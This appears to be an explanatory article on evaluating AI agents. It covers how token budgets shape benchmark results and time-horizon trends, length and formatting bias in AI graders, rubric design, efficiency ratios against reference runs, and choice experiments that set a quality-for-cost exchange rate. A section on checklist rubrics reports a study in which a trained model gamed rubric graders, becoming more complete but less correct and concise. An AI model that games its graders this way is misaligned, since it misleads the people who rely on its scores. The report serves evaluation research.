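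All six models attempted the same five benchmarks using the same software, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an agent's context grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, but an attempt ended if another model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing.

The researchers ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended once it answered correctly. HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, gives partial credit, so the agent learned its score instead.

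The table shows how much the average score rose as the budget increased from the largest that published evaluations typically use to the study's limit. The last column gives the approximate gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budget increases differ so much in size.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
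| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

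Scores on TerminalBench and HealthBench both rose very little, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The HealthBench budget rose more than 600-fold, and every model had levelled off before the typical 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

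AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This is larger than the gains in the table because it covers the range from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Many published software evaluations already allow several million tokens, so they capture most of this improvement. Whether a larger budget helps depends heavily on the starting budget.

How the attempts ended also helps explain the curves. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, so a larger budget would have gone unused. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of attempts ran out of tokens. Evaluators can use these records to tell whether an agent needed more budget or had stopped producing new answers.

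These curves are biased upward because McFadyen and colleagues credited each attempt with its best answer and counted that answer at every larger budget, so a curve can never fall. Counting the first or last answer instead, which is closer to what a user would get, lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

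The researchers also took the results for smaller budgets from the same long attempts. As discussed in the previous section, this can be misleading if an agent would have worked differently with a smaller budget.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether it is better to spend a large budget on one attempt or divide it among ten, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Dividing the budget raised the success rate from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where they treated an answer above the median score as a success, and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was under three percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

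HealthBench scores levelled off for a single attempt, but new attempts still produced better answers. A user would benefit only if they could recognize the best of the ten answers, which is difficult for someone who isn't a doctor when the question is medical.

Ten short attempts can also do worse than one long one. On FrontierMath, this happened with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, probably because a tenth of the budget was too little for some problems. Averaged over the models, dividing the budget began to help only at around 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, compared with about 23,000 on HealthBench.

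### Why one budget cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's researchers also compared the tokens that agents need with the time that people need, using 78 of AISI's cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. For each task, they took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, whichever agent made it. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but stops the agent partway through long ones.

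One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. With a lower limit, the pass rate would have been zero both for models that could finish with more tokens and for models that couldn't.

The token budget has a large effect on the *time horizon*, a popular measure of AI progress. AISI defines it here as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one less capable recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

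The budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. Suppose agents need a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. An older model has the skill for tasks of up to one hour, and a newer one for tasks of up to ten. With a budget of 50 million tokens per task, the measured horizon rises from one hour to ten. With 2.5 million, the newer model runs out of tokens on anything longer than two and a half hours, so the measured horizon rises only from one hour to two and a half.

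AISI found an effect in this direction. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a horizon that doubled every eight months at the lower budget would double every five months at the higher one.

The bias could go the other way if newer models mainly learned to do the same tasks with fewer tokens. A small budget would then be enough for them to finish tasks on which older models ran out of tokens, and progress would look faster than it does at a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks but solved more tasks on all six, so the growing range of tasks they can solve seems to matter more than using fewer tokens.

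The link between human time and tokens is approximate because individual tasks vary a lot, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set, so a rising average does not mean that models improve on every task.

The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should look at the high-budget end of the curve. A company choosing an agent for customer service cares more about whether spending a little more would improve the agent's work.

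### Where extra spending helps

The leaderboard result on reasoning effort and the AISI results can both be right. Kapoor and colleagues compared final scores at two reasoning settings, with at most 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call and gave the agents millions more tokens to use tools, revise and try again. They also counted the best answer, so they would have missed most of the harm from thinking too long.

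Models differ in how well they use a large budget. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier, while later models mostly kept improving. This might partly explain why the 2025 leaderboard found little benefit from extra reasoning, since it tested models of about that age or older.

AISI suggests that extra spending helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing a solution. The results partly support this. Feedback on whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools for checking. Submitting more answers there added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where agents could run code, feedback made no significant difference to the final success rate, perhaps because they could already find many of their own mistakes.

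HealthBench fits this explanation less well. The agents had no tools there either, but telling them their scores made no significant difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, that the AI grader may have been unable to recognize further improvement, or that the software didn't suit the task. If the models lacked the knowledge, feedback couldn't supply it, and they had no way to look it up.

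Most users can't tell an agent whether its answer is right, since those who could would have little need for the agent. The results without feedback are therefore a better guide for them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 points with it. Even the 8.3-point gain depends on someone being able to pick the best answer from everything the agent submitted.

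## How can graders score quality without scoring length?

The frontiers in the previous section all depend on graders, and many graders give longer answers higher scores. *Length bias* is a grader's tendency to prefer longer (or shorter) answers regardless of their content. It is a particular problem for a frontier because longer answers also use more resources. If the quality grader rewards length, it counts part of that extra resource use as quality.

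The table shows three invented configurations, with length measured in words. One grader adds two points per 100 words to the true quality, and another subtracts two.

| Configuration | Words per answer | True quality | Score from a grader that rewards length | Score from a grader that punishes length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 72 | 68 |
| B | 200 | 70 | 74 | 66 |
| C | 300 | 73 | 79 | 67 |

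On true quality, A and C are on the frontier. A dominates B because B's answers are no better and twice as long. The grader that rewards length puts B on the frontier too. The grader that punishes length leaves only A there, even though C's answers are better.

Length bias also changes the exchange rate. If a grader adds b points per word, an evaluator who maximises score − λ × words is really maximising

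quality − (λ − b) × words.

With λ = 0.03, A scores 67 and C scores 64 when the grader measures true quality. If the grader adds 0.02 per word, the effective length penalty falls to 0.01 per word and the evaluator picks C. A grader that subtracts 0.02 per word raises the effective penalty to 0.05, because the evaluator then penalises length twice.

### Padding some answers and cutting others

Longer answers may score higher because they are better, so higher scores alone don't show that a grader is biased toward length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of paired answers to separate length bias from differences in quality.

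For the first set, a model expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. A fair grader should call each pair a tie. The padding preference is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For the second set, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so a good grader should choose the full version.

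| Grader | Padding preference (−1 to 1) | Accuracy on truncated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

High accuracy on the truncated answers doesn't by itself show that a grader judges content, since a grader that always picked the longer answer would score 100%. The first three graders also favoured padding, so they may have chosen the full answers partly for their length. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the full answers without favouring padding, which suggests that their choices depended on content.

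No grader showed either of two worse patterns. A grader with no padding preference and an accuracy near 50% would be unable to tell a complete answer from a truncated one, and a grader that disliked padding and also chose the truncated answers would just be preferring shorter answers.

The samples are small, so Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12, which means six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, could be chance. In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the answer that was meant to be padded was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, even though the longer answer was the unpadded original. He ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the method is now more useful than the individual results.

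The grader's instructions also affected its preference for padding. GPT-4o's preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when it had to reason step by step. A combined prompt, which added a five-part rubric and was run twice with the answers in opposite orders, moved Claude Sonnet 4's preference from −0.12 to +0.14. But it also raised the model's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% on a separate set of 400 comparisons. A prompt can therefore make a grader better overall and more favourable to padding, so evaluators need to test the exact prompt they will use.

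Formatting had an even larger effect. On 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of the five graders chose the version with headings, bullets and bold text 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. Converting answers to plain text before grading removes this difference, but it isn't suitable when the user asked for the formatting.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simpler measure of length bias that works on any pairs of answers where the better one is known. It is the grader's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A grader that is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter has a length bias of 20 percentage points.

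### Forcing answers to the same length

Another approach is to remove the difference in length before grading. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four models compare the summaries in pairs. Each summary had to be about 10% as long as its article.

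The models often missed the word count requested for their summaries. GPT-OSS-120b came within 10% of the target in 60% of its first drafts and Qwen3-235B in half, but Kimi-K2 did so in only a fifth and GLM-4.5-Air in 7%. A program therefore counted the words in each draft and gave the model the count, the target and the difference. The model revised its summary until the length was in the target range, up to 100 drafts. Only four of the 800 summaries never reached that range, and those four came within 17% of the target.

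Among the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though the average gap in length was only 13 or 14 words. After the revisions, the gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%.

Length bias probably explains much of that drop, but perhaps not all of it. Fourteen extra words can add a fact, so a fair grader might also prefer the longer draft. The study has no human ratings to show how often the longer draft was better, and the revisions may have changed more than the length.

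With summaries of matched length, swapping their order reversed the preference in 24–53% of pairs when graders had to pick a winner, depending on the grader and prompt layout. When graders judged each criterion separately, allowing ties and requiring a written analysis of each summary first cut these inconsistencies by 44–65%. However, graders then picked the same winner in both orders only 9–29% of the time, and most comparisons ended in ties.

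### Correcting for length afterwards

Evaluators can also adjust the results statistically without changing the answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an AI grader to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and reports how often the model wins. Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate to the benchmark in 2024, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes.

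The method fits an equation that predicts the grader's verdicts partly from the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = a + b × extra length, in hundreds of words.

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, a model whose answers are 200 words longer has log-odds of 1.0 and wins 73% of the time. Setting the extra length to zero leaves log-odds of 0.2, or a win rate of 55%. According to Borisov and colleagues, the correction made it harder to win by writing longer answers and brought the results closer to those of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes.

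The equation doesn't separate the reasons longer answers win, so if they contain more useful information, b includes some real quality and the correction removes it. Hu and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so that neither has much more room for information.

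Length matching gives no credit for choosing the right length. If a customer needs three facts and an agent gives only one in 20 words, comparing that reply with another 20-word reply may hide the omission. Matching is useful for testing whether a preference depends on length, but a frontier requires quality scores for the answers as users would receive them.

### When longer answers deserve higher scores

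Longer answers can score higher even when the grader makes few mistakes. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and both models' scores rose with length. The grader checked each answer against criteria written by physicians. In a separate check of 1,296 judgments, it agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The longer answers may actually have met more of the criteria, since grading errors probably don't explain most of the increase.

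The same study reports the score per 2,000 characters. Ranking answers by a ratio like this would impose a trade-off between quality and length that nobody chose. An answer that scores 0.3 in 500 characters would get 1.2, while one that scores 0.6 in 2,000 characters would get 0.6, even though its quality score is twice as high.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found evidence that a good answer key can prevent length bias. Six configurations answered 24 exam questions and graded one another's answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for each grader. But one family of models wrote 2.3 times as much as the other and earned almost the same average score, 0.875 against 0.868 out of 1.

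Lin's explanation is that a longer answer to a given question often covers more of the required points, while a wordier style does not raise the score by itself. This is plausible, but the data cover only two model families, so a length bonus could have cancelled out a real difference in quality between them.

Lin also removed parts of the grading instructions for 12 of the questions. When the graders had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, they agreed as well as before (0.888 against 0.880, where 1 would make them interchangeable). When they had neither, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. An evaluator with limited time should therefore probably write a reference answer before a detailed rubric.

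### Why checklists encourage padding

Even a correctly applied rubric can favour padding if it mostly lists things to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

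They then trained a small model to score well on rubrics like these. Three strong AI graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Training optimizes a score harder than selection does, and no humans judged the final answers. Still, a single total would have hidden the losses in correctness and conciseness, which is a good reason to score those two qualities separately from completeness.

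### Graders that punish correct text

Some graders instead penalize length, even when the text is correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, gave six automatic graders error-free translations and added one correct passage at a time. All six scored translations of five passages lower than translations of one, by up to 13.5 points out of 100. One grader's training data contained few long, error-free examples, so the grader had learned to associate length with mistakes.

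Graders of an agent's reports could have the same problem if they subtract points for each suspected error. A grader that wrongly flags one sentence in 50 would make about four false flags in a 200-sentence report but usually none in a ten-sentence one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 1,759 pairs of translations of different lengths that two professional raters had each judged equal in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version in roughly 58–59% of cases. Two small models that had marked down the longer passages in the first test showed almost no preference here. An evaluator therefore has to test extra correct content and extra wording separately.

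### Measuring excess length with YapBench

On questions with an obvious short answer, evaluators can measure excess length without asking a grader. YapBench, the benchmark that Borisov and colleagues introduced, has 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages that need only a brief reply, such as a request for clarification, simple factual questions, and requests for one line of code. Each prompt comes with a *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. The measure is

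excess length = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer),

counted in characters. If the minimal answer is "Paris", the response "The capital of France is Paris." has an excess of 26 characters. The overall score is the average of the median excess for each kind of prompt, so a few enormous responses have little effect. Median excess varied by about a factor of ten across 76 models.

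Because a program does the counting, a grader's preference for length can't affect the result. But a wrong one-character answer has an excess of zero, so evaluators also need a correctness grader. The measure also works only when people agree on what is sufficient, and a research report has no obvious minimal version. An evaluator could include some suitable tasks in an agent's test set, such as asking whether an order has shipped.

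### Simple and complex automated grading

Separate scores are useful, but splitting a rubric into many parts can make grading less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared scores from several grading methods with expert scores. The simplest method gave the grader the whole rubric in one request. The others split the rubric into parts, had an AI model rewrite it, or used software to optimize the prompt. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of the scoring scale.

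| Work graded | Single rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten by AI | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Transcripts of an agent ordering DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The single rubric was best on three of the four sets and within the margin of error on the fourth, the essays. On the biology answers, some weaker models did better when they checked one required item at a time, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

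RAND's headline result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error with the single rubric, mostly reflects the choice of model, because the baselines were weaker models that also used a single rubric. The table is better evidence about the methods, although RAND tested no reasoning models and tuned some of the complex methods on artificial data.

The experts in these tests gave each piece of work one overall score, which the split rubrics were meant to reproduce. Evaluators who score correctness and completeness separately have a different purpose, which is to see where an answer failed. The RAND results still suggest giving each grader one short rubric and dividing it further only if there is evidence that this helps.

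### A sample rubric

Suppose a customer asks about a refund for a late order. The agent has refunded $40, the money will arrive within five working days, and the customer can keep the item. Three graders and a program could assess the reply as follows.

| Part | Information provided | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0–2) | Reply, account record and refund policy | 2: every statement agrees with the record and policy. 1: there is an error, but it would not affect what the customer does. 0: an error could mislead the customer. |
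| Completeness (0–3) | Reply and reference answer | Give one point each for the amount, the arrival time and the fact that the customer can keep the item. A point counts the same in five words or fifty. Nothing else earns credit. |
| Needless material | Reply, customer's messages and reference answer | Quote every passage that the reply could lose without losing a required point, a necessary warning or an answer to something the customer asked. A long reply may contain none. |
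| Cost | Log of the run | A program records dollars, seconds, tool calls and words, and counts the words in the quoted passages. |

The third grader quotes the passages it considers needless so that a person can check its judgment, which is hard to do with only a verbosity rating. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes an AI grader's explanations of eight ratings on a verbosity scale from 0 to 4. Four of the ratings differed from the reference rating, and in two cases the grader had mistaken useful detail for padding.

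Evaluators should penalize needless words only once. If the cost axis already includes the length of the reply, they should not also lower the quality score for those words, and should count them only to explain the length. If the cost axis covers only dollars, they can lower the quality score for needless material.

The evaluator should hide the price, running time, token count, effort setting and model name from the correctness and completeness graders, since they don't need this information. Hiding the reply's length is harder because the graders have to read the reply. One option is to split the reply into individual claims first, as Jung and colleagues did with health conclusions, and compare those with the reference answer. A program can check outcomes such as the account balance without seeing the reply.

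A full transcript shows how much work the agent did, so quality graders should see it only when they need it. A grader might need it to check whether the agent opened another customer's account.

### Testing the graders before use

The evaluator can test these graders on altered copies of real replies:

- A padded copy should keep the same correctness and completeness scores, while the count of needless words rises.
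- A copy with one required point removed should lose exactly one point for completeness.
- A copy with extra correct and relevant information should not lose points for correctness.
- An empty reply should earn nothing for completeness, and the reference answer should earn full marks.

A person should check that each alteration worked as intended, because many of Soumik's expansions came out shorter. The last test is simple but worth running. In Lin's main experiment, the graders gave the empty answers zero in all 432 gradings and gave the reference answers an average of 99% of full marks.

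Small tests detect only large biases. When a grader chooses between two answers and its padding preference is near zero, a test of 50 pairs without ties has a margin of error of about ±0.28. Reducing the margin to ±0.10 takes nearly 400 pairs.

People who know the task should also grade a sample of unaltered replies, using the same rubric and without seeing the costs or the AI graders' scores. The sample should include both short and long replies, because an average can hide length bias. If a grader scores short replies one point higher than people do and long replies five points higher, the average difference of three points hides a four-point bias toward long replies.

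Human scores are an imperfect standard too. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also rated longer summaries more highly. In Zhao and colleagues' clinical study, physicians often disagreed about whether an answer had applied medical evidence correctly. At least two people should therefore grade each reply independently. If they often disagree on a criterion, it probably needs clearer wording.

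The evaluator should repeat these tests whenever the grader's model or prompt changes. If some bias remains, its measured size shows which comparisons to distrust. For example, if the grader adds one point per 100 words, a configuration whose answers are 200 words longer could lead by two points because of that bias alone.

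## How can examples show when extra effort is worth its cost?

A fair grader can show that one answer is two points better than another, but not whether two points are worth an extra dollar. Examples can help an evaluator decide. An efficient run of the same task shows how much of an agent's spending was avoidable. Test tasks requiring different amounts of effort show whether the agent does more work only where it helps. People's choices between pairs of results show how much quality they would give up to save money or time.

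### Comparing a run with an efficient one

*How we build evals for Deep Agents* (Trivedy, Daugherty and colleagues, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, measures efficiency. In its example, a user asks for the current time and weather where they live. The ideal run identifies the user, looks up their location, then requests the time and weather together. The table compares this run with another that also gave the right answer but made an unnecessary call and made independent calls separately.

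| | Ideal run | Inefficient run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 6 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Tool calls | 4 | 5 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Seconds | 8 | 14 | 14/8 = 1.75 |

These ratios get worse gradually, unlike a fixed limit, and they adjust to the size of the task. Two extra steps give a ratio of 1.5 here but only 1.05 on a task whose ideal run takes 40 steps.

LangChain also reports a *solve rate*, which is the ideal number of steps divided by the time taken in seconds, or zero if the agent fails. It is 4/8 = 0.50 for the ideal run and 4/14 ≈ 0.29 for the other run. An average solve rate can hide failures. On tasks like this one, an agent that always succeeds in 14 seconds averages 0.29, while an agent that takes 8 seconds and fails 40% of the time averages 0.30. LangChain reduces this risk by comparing efficiency only among models that are accurate enough.

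The ideal run is hard to know except on simple tasks. Even for the weather question, Trivedy and colleagues note that an agent able to run code could finish faster than their ideal run. For open-ended tasks, they use a run from the best-performing model so far as the reference and update it as models improve. Each update can change an agent's ratio even if the agent stays the same. For example, a 30-step run scores 1.5 against a 20-step reference, but 2.0 once another model does the task in 15 steps. Evaluators should therefore record the raw step counts as well as the ratio.

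A good run can also look wasteful because it took a different route. Suppose the reference run for a research question reads two sources, while the agent reads four and discovers that one of the first two is out of date. The agent read twice as many sources as the reference run, so by that ratio the extra reading looks like waste, even though it prevented an error. Anthropic found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

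Reference runs are therefore better for finding transcripts to read than for passing or failing an agent. A ratio of 2 suggests waste if quality didn't improve. If it did, the evaluator has to decide how much extra effort the improvement is worth. Transcripts with ratios below 1 are also worth reading, since the agent may have skipped a check.

### Including tasks that don't need the effort

If every test task requires a search, an agent that always searches will score well. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested web search in its Claude.ai chatbot. It wrote some test questions that needed a search, such as one about the weather, and others that the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

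Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a larger balanced test for reasoning, *OptimalThinkingBench*, with 1,460 easy questions and 610 hard ones. For most of the easy questions, they required a model to answer correctly eight times out of eight. They chose hard tasks on which a small model that reasons before answering beat a much larger one that doesn't.

On the easy questions, they measured the share of answers that were correct and used fewer than t reasoning tokens, then averaged that share over every limit t from 0 to 1,000. A correct answer that uses n tokens passes only the limits above n, so its average score is

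1 − n/1,000, or zero if n is above 1,000.

Averaging over all the limits therefore turns a fixed limit into a constant penalty of 0.001 per token, at least for the first 1,000 tokens. The table shows two models with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Reasoning | Easy questions, score after token price | Hard questions, accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
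| Qwen3-235B | On | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |

An evaluator would switch reasoning off for both models if the test had only easy questions, and on if it had only hard ones. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried several ways to make models reason only when it helps, but these often improved results on one set of questions and worsened them on the other.

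The combined score, a harmonic mean, depends on the penalty per token. Qwen3 averaged 1,632 reasoning tokens on the easy questions, and at this penalty any answer that long gets no credit, even if it is correct. With a much lower penalty, Qwen3 would have had a higher combined score with reasoning on.

A small balanced set for a research agent could contain these four tasks:

| Task | Needs a search? | Needs checking? | Needs a long answer? |
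|---|---|---|---|
| Explain to a first-time buyer how a mortgage works | No | No | Yes |
| What is the European Central Bank's deposit rate today? | Yes | No, the bank's own site settles it | No |
| What is the total of the 40 expenses in this file? | No | Yes, it is easy to miss one | No |
| Should our company try a four-day week? Set out the evidence | Yes | Yes, studies may conflict | Yes |

For each kind of effort, two tasks need it and two don't. Any two columns also contain all four combinations of yes and no, so an agent can't do well by, say, writing a long answer whenever it searches. Statisticians call this a *fractional factorial design*.

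An agent that never searches will probably fail the second and fourth tasks, while one that always searches may get all four right, so its waste will show only in the resources it uses. These tasks should stay out of the agent's prompt, partly because examples in a prompt can lead newer models to try fewer approaches.

A real set needs several tasks of each kind. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start. The results also need weighting by how often users make each kind of request, because a balanced set rarely matches real use. Suppose a search adds 40 points of quality when a task needs it and nothing otherwise. Always searching then adds an average of 20 points per task on a balanced set, where half the tasks need a search, but only 4 points if one real request in ten needs one.

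### Asking people to choose between two results

Few people can say how many points of quality a dollar is worth to them, but most can choose between two results when they see what each one cost. Economists call a series of such questions a *discrete choice experiment*. The usual analysis follows work by the economist Daniel McFadden in the 1970s and assumes that

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·Δquality − b·Δcost))).

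Here Δquality is A's quality minus B's, and Δcost is A's cost minus B's. The coefficient a describes how strongly each point of quality affects the choice, and b describes the effect of each dollar. Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that best fit the choices people made.

A person is equally likely to choose either result when a·Δquality = b·Δcost. The exchange rate is b/a, the number of extra quality points needed to justify an extra dollar. If a is 0.10 per point and b is 0.80 per dollar, the rate is 8 points per dollar.

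Take configurations R and T from the first section. T scores 2 points more than R and costs $1.20 more, so

0.10 × 2 − 0.80 × 1.20 = −0.76,

and people would prefer T about 32% of the time. Subtracting cost at 8 points per dollar leaves 59.2 for P, 66.0 for Q, 83.6 for R, 78.4 for S and 76.0 for T, so R is the best single choice.

If a and b both double, the exchange rate stays at 8, but the share who prefer T falls to about 18%. The trade-off therefore depends only on the ratio of the coefficients, while their size reflects how consistent the choices are.

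The model can include other factors, such as waiting time. If each extra minute of waiting has a coefficient of 0.05, saving a minute is worth 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 points of quality, or 0.05/0.80 ≈ 6 cents. To estimate this, the evaluator needs some pairs in which the slower result is cheaper. If the slower result always costs more, the evaluator can't tell whether people were avoiding the wait or the price.

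How precise the rate has to be depends on the options. In the earlier price sweep, R was best at any rate from about 1.7 to 42.9 points per dollar, so a rough estimate is enough. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), the best of four agent configurations switched from one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to one using o4-mini at about 5.1 percentage points of success per dollar. An evaluator who could only estimate the rate as between 3 and 8 could not choose between those two.

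The formula also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price. Some people may care more about proportional increases, so that going from $1 to $2 matters as much to them as going from $10 to $20. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026) takes this approach and defines its exchange rate as the number of points needed to justify doubling a cost. An evaluator can fit both versions and keep the one that better predicts choices not used in the fitting.

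### Which pairs to show

We learn almost nothing about the exchange rate from some pairs. For example, R dominates S, so anyone paying attention should choose R. One or two such pairs are still useful for spotting people who click at random.

Every other pair has a break-even rate, equal to the difference in quality divided by the difference in cost. If we ignore noise, a person who chooses the higher-cost result has an exchange rate below the break-even rate, and a person who chooses the lower-cost result has one above it. An evaluator who only has to pick one of the five configurations could ask about just two pairs, P against R and R against T, because the best choice changes at their break-even rates.

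To estimate the rate itself, the evaluator should look for pairs whose results clearly differ but that people still find hard to choose between. Suppose a is 0.10 and the rate could be either 8 or 16 points per dollar. If the results are 1 point and 12.5 cents apart, people would choose the better one 50% of the time at a rate of 8 and 48% at a rate of 16, which are very hard to tell apart. If the results are 20 points and $2.50 apart, the shares are 50% and 12%. With a hundred independent choices on that second pair, the margin of error would be about ±1.6 points per dollar around a rate of 8.

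The evaluator doesn't know the rate in advance, so it makes sense to use earlier answers to choose later pairs. Researchers in interactive multi-objective optimization have done this for decades. In a 1976 method by Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius, a decision-maker accepts or rejects proposed trade-offs, and each answer rules out the weights that conflict with it.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses a newer method to match people with AI models. The software chooses pairs of models that the person might like, with a bonus for models whose appeal is still uncertain. It also penalizes expensive models when the search is spending too fast. In a study with 51 people, it found cheaper models than a method that ignored cost, and participants rated the cheaper models as similar or better in quality. But because the software is designed to find a favourite model,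 it concentrates on likely winners and may not choose the comparisons that would best reveal an exchange rate between quality and cost.

Healthcare researchers have run many choice experiments. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 experiments in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between versions of a medical AI tool. The versions differed in three to eight features, most often six, and each person usually made 5 to 12 choices. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of 30 settings.

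When an agent's task is pass or fail, a single pair of results shows either no difference in quality or a total one, so the evaluator can describe a batch of tasks instead. For example, one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks for $80, and another completes 92 for $200. For written work, people can read two real reports with the price and waiting time above each. The evaluator then takes Δquality from the graders' scores, so any length bias in the graders will also distort the exchange rate.

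### What people's choices have shown so far

The largest collections of paired choices come from websites where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for one. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fitted a choice model to 115,396 votes from one such site, Arena. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. With everything else equal, an average voter would choose an answer scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time, and would choose an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time.

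So by these estimates, the average voter would slightly prefer a longer answer scored 7 to a shorter one scored 10, perhaps because longer answers contained useful material that the accuracy score missed. Arena's visitors also chose to spend time comparing answers. Someone who reads fifty agent reports a day might well choose differently, so evaluators should ask the people who will use the results which they prefer.

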